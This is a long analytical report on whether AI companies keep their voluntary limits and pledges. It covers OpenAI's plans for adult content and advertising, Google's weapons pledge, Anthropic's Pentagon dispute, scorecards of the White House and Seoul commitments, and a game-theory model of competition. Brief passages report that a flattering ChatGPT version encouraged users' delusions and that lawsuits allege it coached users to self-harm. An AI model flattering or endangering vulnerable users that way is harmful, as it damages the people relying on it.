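The case for law assumes that the government wants to restrain developers. In January 2025 President Trump revoked executive orders that had set federal safety requirements for AI. He has since argued for lighter rules by citing the danger of China catching up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful that some Republicans would cooperate.

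When the government is permissive, a company's own limit may be the only one, and a developer that keeps it does some good. The form of a public rule also matters, because a president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while repealing a statute takes a vote in Congress. Even a statute depends on officials willing to enforce it.

A government that dislikes regulation may still intervene when alarmed. Axios reports that in the summer of 2026 the administration twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models because of fears about cyberattacks, first with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It had no settled procedure for doing so. Amodei wants a defined process for blocking models, so that officials cannot make arbitrary decisions in secret. This would benefit developers as well as the public, because developers could know in advance what would get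 a model blocked.

Some politicians think even this asks too little of the law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to Amodei's essay by saying "Laws are better" than blog posts. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban AI too powerful for people to control, which is stricter than any voluntary commitment a company has offered.

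## Whether companies stick to the products they refuse

Many of the products that AI companies refuse to make are legal, so for now the companies decide whether to make them. Outsiders can check these refusals more easily than most promises, since anyone can see whether a product is on sale. The best-documented case is OpenAI's policy on sexual content, which changed several times in two years.

### Altman's example

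In August 2025, as OpenAI released its model GPT-5, the video journalist Cleo Abram interviewed Sam Altman. According to The Singju Post's transcript, *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), she contrasted winning the race with building the AI future that would be best for most people, and asked for a decision that was "best for the world but not best for winning". Altman answered that people trust ChatGPT because it tries to help them, and does not try to keep them using it all day or "get you to buy something". He said OpenAI could quickly raise growth or revenue in ways that would be "very misaligned" with that aim, and was sometimes tempted to do so.

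Abram pressed him for a specific decision. After a five-second pause, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*, he said that OpenAI had not put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT "yet". When Abram remarked that one would probably increase the time people spent using ChatGPT, he replied, "Apparently it does."

He probably had a competitor in mind. A month earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had added animated companions to its chatbot, Grok, including a highly sexualised anime character called Ani. At a dinner with reporters that August, Altman predicted that some companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" and added, "You will not see us do that." PC Gamer's *'You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots'* quotes him as saying that OpenAI did not want to exploit people in fragile mental states by accident. His dinner remark was a promise, whereas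 his remark to Abram described only what OpenAI had done so far, and the word "yet" left the company free to change course.

In October OpenAI told developers that it would allow "mature (18+) experiences" in apps that run on ChatGPT once age checks were in place, according to Tangermann (2025). Later that month Altman posted that from December the company would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults". 404 Media's *ChatGPT’s Hail Mary* quotes the start of his explanation, in which he wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many users without mental health problems.

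The announcement seems to have been hasty. Several people told Semafor that Altman had not planned the comment and that it surprised OpenAI's publicity team. Staff had no warning either, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hours earlier, the company had introduced a council of outside experts to advise it on users' wellbeing.

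### Whether erotica broke the promise

Futurism called the change a "pretty astonishing reversal". OpenAI disagreed, telling Fortune that the plan built on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*).

The history of that document supports OpenAI on one point, because it shows that the company had been moving towards text erotica for more than a year when Altman spoke to Abram. The first version, from May 2024, barred the models from producing erotica, but in a note beside the rule OpenAI said it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer such material in "age-appropriate contexts" (Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content*). A spokesperson told Quartz at the time that OpenAI had "no intention to create AI-generated pornography". In February 2025 the company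 relaxed the rule to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts, but kept its ban on sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. It explained that many people wanted a "grown-up mode", according to a user who quoted the explanation in the forum thread *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*.

An avatar is also a different product because it has a face, a voice and a fixed personality, and is there whenever the user returns. A model can write erotic stories on request without any of these. OpenAI's planned mode would have produced erotic text but no erotic images, voice or video, and the company's spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. On a literal reading, OpenAI kept to both of Altman's August remarks.

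His reasons are harder to reconcile with the October plan. He had told Abram that OpenAI turned down features that would increase growth but be bad for its users. But according to the Journal's investigation, he also suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. He had told reporters that he wanted to protect fragile users, but his October announcement also promised a version of ChatGPT that would act like a friend and seem very "human-like" to anyone who wanted that.

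This second feature may have been the more serious one. Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on the character of Anthropic's models, said in response to the announcement that AI romantic relationships worried her more than AI erotica because they could leave users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company". By her reasoning, Altman's critics focused on the less dangerous half of his plan. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Nolan that erotic content is itself a form of emotional engagement with a model. If Ji is right, a text-only mode could lead to the attachment Altman said he wanted to avoid, and the difference between text and an avatar matters less than OpenAI implied.

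He already had evidence of how strong such attachments could be. He told Abram that an overly flattering version of ChatGPT had encouraged delusions in some users with fragile mental states. When OpenAI fixed the problem, other users begged for the old version back because nobody else in their lives had ever been supportive of them.

### Why the erotica never arrived

OpenAI missed the December date, then a second target in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the mode again to prioritize other work, but still planned to launch it, telling Axios that "getting the experience right" would take more time (TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*). On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. OpenAI told the newspaper it wanted to research the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment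 before deciding. Reuters' *OpenAI indefinitely pauses plans to release erotic chatbot, FT says* (2026) also reports that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on core products.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content and that engineers found it hard to undo this selectively. When they trained the models on data that included sexual material, the models also wrote scenes of incest and bestiality, which the engineers struggled to filter out.

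The age check was another problem. OpenAI planned to estimate users' ages from how they used ChatGPT instead of asking everyone for identification. According to the Journal, the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so roughly 12 million of them could have got through. Even an error rate of 0.1% would have admitted 100,000. OpenAI told Nolan that it would give anyone whose age was uncertain the teenage version until they proved they were adults. This makes the check safer for children, but a more cautious setting also requires more adults to prove their age before they can have an erotic conversation, and some would rather go elsewhere.

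People inside and close to the company also objected. In January 2026 the wellbeing council unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The council had no veto, and OpenAI had already told it that the mode would go ahead. Some employees asked how erotica served OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of product policy, also opposed the plan, and OpenAI later dismissed her. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes the dismissal to an accusation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and not to her opposition.

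The investors' objection may have been decisive. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and it had just listed them among its main business risks. It was also closing its video generator, Sora, to concentrate on tools for businesses.

In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the adult-content mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests. There was no sign of a launch by early December. The legal risk had grown in October, when the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

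ChatGPT therefore ended 2026 with neither the avatar nor the erotica, as a listener in August 2025 might have expected from Altman's answer. But his answer did little to cause this. OpenAI tried to sell erotica, found it difficult and risky, and postponed it. The company has not promised never to try again.

OpenAI has kept one part of the policy throughout, its ban on sexual content involving minors. In November 2026 it added a warning screen and a 24-hour suspension for users who request such content (The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026)). It also developed a tool that scores images for signs of abuse. In early tests, the tool found the same number of abusive images while flagging 48% fewer images for human review. Criminal law and nearly universal public opinion support this ban, and no competitor gains respectable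 customers by ignoring it, so it is weak evidence of how long a company will keep a limit that rests on its own judgment alone.

### Grok and Microsoft

xAI took the opposite course. After the companions it added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator, and by August 2025 critics were accusing the app of producing sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift and others. Early in 2026 users flooded X, Musk's social network, with pictures that Grok had altered to undress people, including some minors. Thubron reports that some regions banned the tool, that xAI faced threats of legal action, and that the pressure forced the company to change it.

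xAI made no refusal to keep or break, but its case shows how little OpenAI's restraint could do for the women in those pictures, most of whom had probably never opened Grok. The usual worry is that a careless competitor drags careful companies down. Here the careless company seems to have had the opposite effect, at least for a time, because according to Thubron the scandal gave OpenAI's investors good reason to worry about adult mode.

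Microsoft also set a clear limit in October 2025, when its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would not build chatbots for erotica. Microsoft probably gave up little by doing so, because it sells software to employers, schools and governments, whose purchasing departments would not welcome an erotic chatbot from their email provider. Semafor's reporter similarly predicted that OpenAI would never open Sora to erotica because doing so would be "toxic for the company's brand".

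Companies could make money from adult AI products, however. Nolan cites an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that specialist adult AI platforms had captured 14.5% of a market that the subscription site OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5% a year earlier. Most of the companies that served this demand were small and attracted little attention. A large company with business customers has more to lose from the same product, so a refusal by Microsoft is weaker evidence of principle than the same refusal by a start-up that relies on subscriptions.

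### Google's pledge on weapons

Some refusals concern what customers may do with a model. Google published a set of AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications Google would not pursue, including weapons, which it defined as technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that violates international norms. Google said it would still work with the armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

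The pledge seems to have affected at least one decision. In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. Google might well have lost the bid anyway, so nobody can say how much money its principles cost it.

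In February 2025 Google removed the list. It cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead the technology's development. In its new principles, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights, but no longer named uses it would refuse.

The pledge lasted more than six and a half years, longer than most frontier developers have existed. But Google could remove it easily, because it had written the list alone and did not need the consent of the employees whose protest had produced it. A defender of the change could make a serious argument that the world had become more dangerous since 2018 and that a democracy's armed forces need good technology. That would be a reason to revise the list in public, item by item. Google instead removed the whole list, including the limit on surveillance, which the need for better weapons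 does not explain.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic had a dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Anthropic was already willing to work with the military, so its refusal was much narrower than Google's pledge.

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, permits a broader range of uses. It lets the department use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to operational requirements and safety and oversight protocols (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*). OpenAI emphasised these safeguards when critics objected.

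The two approaches lead to different results only where the law is permissive. If an agency legally bought location records from a data broker and asked a model to work out which of a million residents attended protests, a lawful-purposes clause would allow the analysis unless one of the accompanying safeguards blocked it, while a ban on mass domestic surveillance would forbid it. The case for the lawful-purposes clause is that elected lawmakers, not a company, should decide what the armed forces may do. Friedman objected to unelected executives on similar grounds. The case for the ban is that surveillance law predates software that can read a million records in an afternoon, so the law may permit something that no legislature considered.

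Neither of Anthropic's terms is precise. An agency could argue that tracking 5,000 suspects is not "mass" surveillance, or that a drone is not "fully" autonomous because an officer approved the mission that morning. Outsiders would have little chance of learning who was right, because much military work is secret, and a developer may know little about how soldiers use a model on a classified network.

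A developer that refuses in this way risks losing more than the business it turns down. A customer that dislikes the restriction can take all of its work elsewhere, including the translation and logistics work that the developer was happy to do. Other customers may also hesitate if they fear being caught up in a quarrel with the government. If Anthropic loses such work because of its position and still holds to it, this is better evidence of commitment than anything in OpenAI's or Microsoft's record on erotica. It is much weaker evidence that nobody will build the weapons, since the Pentagon has other suppliers.

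### Advertising

OpenAI also changed its position on advertising. In 2024 Altman called it a "last resort" for the company's business. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and the test began the following month with American adults on the free version or the cheapest subscription. The company promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT tells people.

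Five months before the announcement, Altman had said that users trusted ChatGPT partly because it was not trying to sell them anything. As with the avatar, OpenAI can defend the literal words, since a labelled advertisement below an answer does not make the answer a sales pitch. But a company that earns money from advertising gains when people spend more time with its product, and Altman had told Abram that OpenAI passed up ways to get people to spend more time in ChatGPT. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the advertising incentive affects the chatbot's design.

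In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of advertising. It argued that people bring personal problems to a chatbot and should not have to wonder whether its advice serves an advertiser. It also said it would explain its reasons if it ever had to reconsider, a commitment OpenAI did not make when it called advertising a "last resort". The promise costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, because Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and has far fewer free users who could be shown ads. Anthropic also made the promise as part of a marketing campaign aimed at OpenAI's change of course.

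### The refusals compared

The table applies the five tests from the start of the report to each of these refusals. xAI is missing because it refused nothing.

| Refusal | Specific? | Does the company give anything up? | Hard to reverse? | Can outsiders check? | Does it work if rivals do not follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no sexbot avatar (2025) | Partly; it did not cover text erotica | Perhaps some growth | No | Yes | For ChatGPT's users only |
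| Microsoft: no erotic chatbots (2025) | Yes | Very little | No | Yes | For its own users only |
| Google: no AI for weapons (2018 to 2025) | Partly; much depended on a product's main purpose | Probably some military work | No; Google removed it | The text, but few of the contracts | Hardly; armed forces can buy elsewhere |
| Anthropic: no mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons (2026) | Partly; both terms need definitions | It puts military business at risk | Somewhat; giving way after a public dispute would be embarrassing | Hardly | Hardly, for the same reason |
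| OpenAI: advertising only as a "last resort" (2024 to 2026) | No | Some revenue, until 2026 | No | Yes | For ChatGPT's users only |
| Anthropic: no advertising in Claude (2026) | Yes | Some revenue | Slightly; it promised to explain any change | Yes | For Claude's users only |

No refusal does well on every test, and the refusals that are easiest to check tend to cost companies the least. Anyone with an account can see whether Claude shows advertisements, and Anthropic can manage without them. The military limits involve larger sums and graver harms, but the public can learn whether they hold only from the company, the customer or a leak. None of the six refusals is very hard to reverse, and the two that have ended were ended by the companies that made them.

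The last column depends on whom a refusal is meant to protect. A limit on advertising or companion chatbots mainly protects the company's own users, so it works for them even if every competitor does the opposite. A limit on weapons is meant to protect people who will never be customers, and it does so only if other suppliers refuse too. The same distinction applies when companies withhold entire models on safety grounds.

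### What a refusal is evidence of

Suppose a developer could earn $300 million a year from an erotic companion, but expects to pay $200 million a year in legal claims and lose $150 million from business customers who dislike the association. Refusing to offer the product saves $50 million a year, so even a developer with no concern for its users would refuse. The developer might be sincere in saying it refused on principle, but the refusal would not be evidence of that. If the expected claims were only $50 million and no business customers minded, refusing would cost $250 million a year, and a developer that still refused would be showing that it valued something more than the money.

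Altman's example is hard to place between these two cases. He told Abram that an avatar would increase the time people spent in ChatGPT, which suggests that refusing to build one was a sacrifice. OpenAI's investors later thought even the milder text mode had little upside. Both could be right, because extra use is worth little to a company if it leads to lawsuits. OpenAI was willing to offer erotica two months after he spoke, so it probably refused the avatar partly because of that product's particular risks and image, as well as on the principle of putting users before growth.

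A refusal made for commercial reasons still protects people while it lasts. A teenager who cannot open an erotic chat with ChatGPT is equally safe whether OpenAI acted out of conscience or fear of lawsuits. But the motive helps predict whether the refusal will last. A company that refuses because of lawsuits is likely to reconsider once courts rule in its favour or its age checks improve. OpenAI's plan to do more research first is consistent with that.

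A costly refusal is better evidence, though a company may also gain from it. If Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon attracts engineers who do not want to work on weapons, easier recruitment makes up for some of the lost business, which is how Amodei's race to the top is supposed to work. The refusal is then a less reliable sign of selflessness, but the policy is more likely to last because the company has a continuing reason to keep it.

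Google's experience shows that even a costly refusal may not last. It withdrew from bidding for a very large contract a few months after making its pledge, but it still dropped the pledge in 2025. By then, the employees who had protested could no longer stop the change, and Google saw military work differently. A sacrifice is evidence of what a company's leaders value at the time, under the competition they then face.

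The public would learn more from a company's refusal to build a product if the company also committed to the reason behind it. Altman ruled out one kind of chatbot, and the next plan fell just outside his description. He could also have promised that OpenAI would not launch any feature that increased time spent in ChatGPT until it had published research on how the feature affected users' relationships and mental health. The October announcement would then have had to wait for that research, which OpenAI proposed only after shelving the product.

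## Whether companies keep their safety pledges

Safety pledges are harder to check than product refusals, because outsiders cannot see how a company guards its model weights or how hard its testers try to get a dangerous answer out of a model. Researchers have therefore mostly judged them by what companies publish about themselves.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed study of the eight commitments that companies made to the White House in 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the original text, and scored all 16 signatories, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They counted only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports.

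Two of the researchers separately judged each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 363, about three-quarters, and the whole team discussed the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52%, although the figure is one or two points higher in parts of the published paper. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple met four (13%), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Average scores varied widely between commitments.

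| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither got full marks automatically |
| Report publicly on new models | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five published tests for severe dangers |
| Research societal risks | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
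| Share information | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government |
| Test models by attacking them | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk on the White House's list |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company had a lasting programme to help citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
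| Protect model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The figure for model weights rises to 23% in some of the paper's tables. In those tables, Wang and colleagues gave Palantir full marks because it does not appear to train frontier models. Half of Palantir's 14 points were automatic credit for commitments that did not apply to it, and it met only seven of the other 23 indicators.

Early signatories scored higher than late ones, with the July 2023 group averaging 69% and the September group 45%, according to the version that Wang and colleagues published in October 2025. Both groups had more than 15 months to document their work, so the researchers suspect that the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, but they were also all the July signatories except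 Inflection, which scored 37%. Because these groups overlap so much, the data cannot show whether companies scored higher because they signed early, joined the forum, or were large, with plenty of staff to write reports.

The scores also can't show whether signing changed what companies did, because nobody scored the same companies before July 2023. OpenAI's 83% is consistent with Slaughter and May's suspicion that the first signatories were promising to do what they were already doing.

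### How one point is won or lost

In 2023 the companies agreed to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". A company earned the point for this pledge only if it had stated publicly that it restricts access to the weights themselves. Restrictions on data or code did not count.

OpenAI passed because it had described an internal service called AccessManager, which controls who can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Anthropic failed because its scaling policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically mention restricting access to weights. Cohere failed because it had written about limiting access to its cloud systems rather than to weights. Wang and colleagues passed Google, but their explanation cites only access controls for "necessary personnel" and does not mention weights, so they seem to have treated Google more leniently than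 Anthropic.

Anthropic very probably does restrict access to its weights, which are among its most valuable property. It scored zero because a document didn't include a sentence saying so. OpenAI's point likewise depends on its own account of AccessManager, which the researchers could not test.

### Who published a framework

One promise in the Seoul pledge is much easier to check because it had a deadline. Signatories' safety frameworks were due before the Paris summit of February 2025. By late 2025 the list of signatories had grown from 16 to 20, but only 12 had published a framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The other eight were about ten months late.

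At least one of the eight was still missing in the summer of 2026. The Chinese developer Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu.ai, had not published a framework when researchers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) finished collecting evidence in June. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also urged Mistral, the French signatory, to publish a full framework. Alibaba and DeepSeek had none either, but they had not signed the Seoul pledge to publish one.

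Missing this deadline is the clearest failure in the record, because the signatories set the date themselves and could have met it with a short document. The pledge concerned frontier models, so a signatory that trains none might think it has little to write. Mistral and Z.ai cannot easily make that argument, because both sell large models of their own.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

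A company can publish a framework and still promise very little in it. Stelling and her colleagues at the research group SaferAI compared the 12 frameworks with risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four groups: how a company finds risks, how it measures them and decides which are tolerable, how it reduces them, and who inside the company is responsible. For each of the 780 scores, they gave a supporting quotation, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

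Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic's score means that its written framework contains about a third of what the researchers would expect from an industry with decades of practice, not that the company keeps a third of its promises. The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

To allow for this, they also calculated that a company copying the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest on the responsibility criteria, where the best practices combined would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. A company needs no scientific breakthrough to appoint a senior officer in charge of risk, but only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

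Other gaps reflect harder problems. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most also scored near zero on looking for dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Whether a company has kept its word depends mostly on how its pledge is worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and leave unclear who would make the final decision. If a model crosses a threshold and the company's leaders discuss a pause for ten minutes and then carry on, they have kept a promise to consider pausing but would have broken a promise to pause.

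### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index is broader. Its July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous capabilities to whistleblower protection. Staff collected the evidence, partly by sending companies a questionnaire, and seven outside experts graded each area on the American school grading scale. The overall grade is the average of these grades.

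| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F |

Four companies' grades fell and one company's rose. The panel gave its lowest grades for "existential safety", or plans to keep control of superintelligence, where no company earned more than a D+. The reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

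The grades measure more than whether companies keep their promises. No company has promised a complete plan for controlling superintelligence, so a poor grade for lacking one is a judgment about what companies ought to do. Two of the ten indicators for sharing information are whether a company answered the institute's questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. A company whose leaders disagree with that statement therefore loses credit even if it has kept all its promises.

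The questionnaire may also affect the grades. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the December edition. Five also answered in 2026, and all five ranked above the four that did not. Perhaps careless companies are more likely to ignore questionnaires, but some of the difference between a D- and an F may come from not replying.

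Even so, the index is useful because the panel judges what companies do as well as what they write. On safety frameworks, xAI received a D despite having published one, while Z.ai, which has not, received a D-. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. Meta's written whistleblower policy scored reasonably well, but the institute objected that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

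### Late reports and a disputed limit

In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, without the safety report it had promised the White House for significant new models. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model internally. It published a short report about three weeks later, which several experts criticised for lacking detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments, and the company replied that it was fulfilling them.

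Calling the model "experimental" is a weak excuse for the delay, because members of the public were already using it. A report is most valuable in the first weeks, when users and outside researchers know least about the model. But Google did publish the report, and nobody has shown that the delay hurt anyone. The fairest description is that Google kept its promise late, although the promise set no deadline.

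OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without its usual safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The 2023 pledge covered only models that surpassed the "current industry frontier", so whether OpenAI broke it depends on what "current" means. If it means 2023, GPT-4.1 was probably covered, since OpenAI presented it as an improvement on GPT-4's successor. If it means the day of release, the pledge did not cover the model, because OpenAI was already selling stronger ones.

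xAI published a draft framework in February 2025, in time for the Paris summit, and said that it would produce a revised version within three months. May passed without one, and xAI offered no public explanation at the time. The new version appeared in August.

The most serious dispute concerns Anthropic's military limits. After a strike in the American campaign against Iran reportedly killed about 120 children, journalists pressed Dario Amodei on whether his company's model had played a part. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used the model, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human had made the final decision. He may be right about the wording of the limits, but a company that does not know how a customer used its model has to take the customer's word that a human decided.

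### Which way the scores err

Wang and her colleagues gave companies no credit for practices they did not disclose, which makes secretive companies look worse than they are. This probably explains many of the zeros for protecting model weights, since describing security measures in detail helps attackers, but it does not explain all of them. At least one company had published enough to earn the point on each of the three indicators for weights, so the others could have disclosed something without much risk.

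Treating a published policy as proof of conduct has the opposite effect. Suppose two companies each make 30 promises. One keeps 24 but documents only 15, while the other keeps 12 but documents 24. The first scores 50% and the second 80%, although the first has kept twice as many. Wang and colleagues also ignored conduct that counted against a company. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though end-to-end encryption prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on its platforms.

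Vague promises also raise scores. The White House text committed companies "generally" to "advancing privacy", and a single publication on privacy could be enough to earn the point. SaferAI marks vague wording down, which is why Anthropic can score 34% on its measure and 80% on the other without contradiction.

Lists of broken promises are biased against companies that make specific commitments. People noticed xAI's delay because it had named a date. Similarly, the eight Seoul signatories without a framework count as having broken a promise, whereas a company that had promised only to "work towards" one would not. A company with no documented breaches may be unusually reliable, or it may have promised nothing specific enough to be caught breaking.

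The score for public reporting is probably the most trustworthy of the eight, because the companies promised to publish, so failing to publish breaks the promise. Only five of the 16 companies had published tests of their main model for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons. Some of the other 11 could argue that their models were too weak to fall under the commitment, but Microsoft and Nvidia, which both publish other details of their models, could easily have said so.

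Companies' own progress reports are not enough to show whether they kept their pledges. Meta claimed to have met the commitment on sharing information by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for information shared beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited its rewards for finding security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems. Wang and colleagues suggest that governments ask each signatory to report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, what it did for each commitment and whether it changed anything because of the pledge. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its commitments alongside the steps it has taken, and other signatories could do the same.

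## Whether limits survive competition

A company can keep a promise for years and then drop it when a rival starts to catch up. Game theorists model this problem as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which two players would both gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to.

### A game between two companies

Suppose Arden and Birch are the only frontier developers, and each has promised not to release new models until it has tested them thoroughly. Each must now decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to keep this limit. The table shows their profits in billions of dollars, using invented figures.

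| | Birch keeps its limit | Birch drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Arden keeps its limit | Arden 6, Birch 6 | Arden 2, Birch 8 |
| Arden drops its limit | Arden 8, Birch 2 | Arden 3, Birch 3 |

If Birch keeps its limit, Arden earns 8 by dropping its own and 6 by keeping it. If Birch drops its limit, Arden earns 3 by dropping its own and 2 by keeping it. Arden does better by dropping its limit whatever Birch does, and the same is true of Birch. Both therefore drop their limits and earn 3 each, although they would have earned 6 each if both had kept them.

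Suppose a contract or law fines any company 2.5 for dropping its limit. If Birch keeps its limit, Arden earns 5.5 by dropping and 6 by keeping. If Birch drops its limit, Arden earns 0.5 by dropping and 2 by keeping. Arden now keeps its limit either way, and so does Birch. The fine has to be more than 2 because that is what a company gains by being the only one to drop its limit. With a fine of 1.5, Arden would still drop its limit if it expected Birch to keep its own.

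The fine works only if it applies to both companies. If Birch is in another country or never signed, it faces no fine, so it drops its limit and earns 8. Arden keeps its limit to avoid the fine and earns 2, less than the 3 it would have earned with no agreement. Arden therefore has a good reason not to sign until Birch does.

The game leaves out several things that could make limits last longer, including reputation. If Arden would lose more than 2 in staff and customers by dropping its limit, the loss works like a fine. Amodei's race to the top relies on this effect.

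The companies may also share the cost of a disaster. Suppose each dropped limit adds a 15% chance of an accident that costs each company 20, which is an expected cost of 3 each. Dropping its limit alone would then earn Arden 2 instead of 5, so it does better to keep the limit. The same is true if Birch has dropped its own. But if Arden thinks the added chance is only 3%, the expected cost is 0.6 and Arden drops its limit. Two companies with the same values can therefore behave differently because they disagree about the risk, and neither counts the harm to the public.

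Finally, companies compete over many models, so a company that drops its limit now may face retaliation later. Suppose that each company keeps its limit until the other drops one, and then drops its own for good. Dropping first earns 8 once and 3 in every later round, while keeping the limit earns 6 each round. Keeping the limit is the better choice if the chance of another round is above 40%. If a company takes an extra round to notice that its rival has dropped its limit, that chance has to be above about 63%. Limits therefore last longer when companies can check on each other, and they are most fragile when a company believes that the next model will decide the race.

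### Anthropic's revised scaling policy

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, Anthropic promised to pause until its safeguards were ready and allowed exceptions only in an extreme emergency. This came close to a promise to keep the limit whatever rivals did.

The policy affected a release in February 2025. Shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help someone make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Anthropic was about to raise money at a valuation of more than $61 billion. Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Amodei called the decision "painful". A week's delay is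 a small sacrifice, but he accepted it without knowing how long the tests would take.

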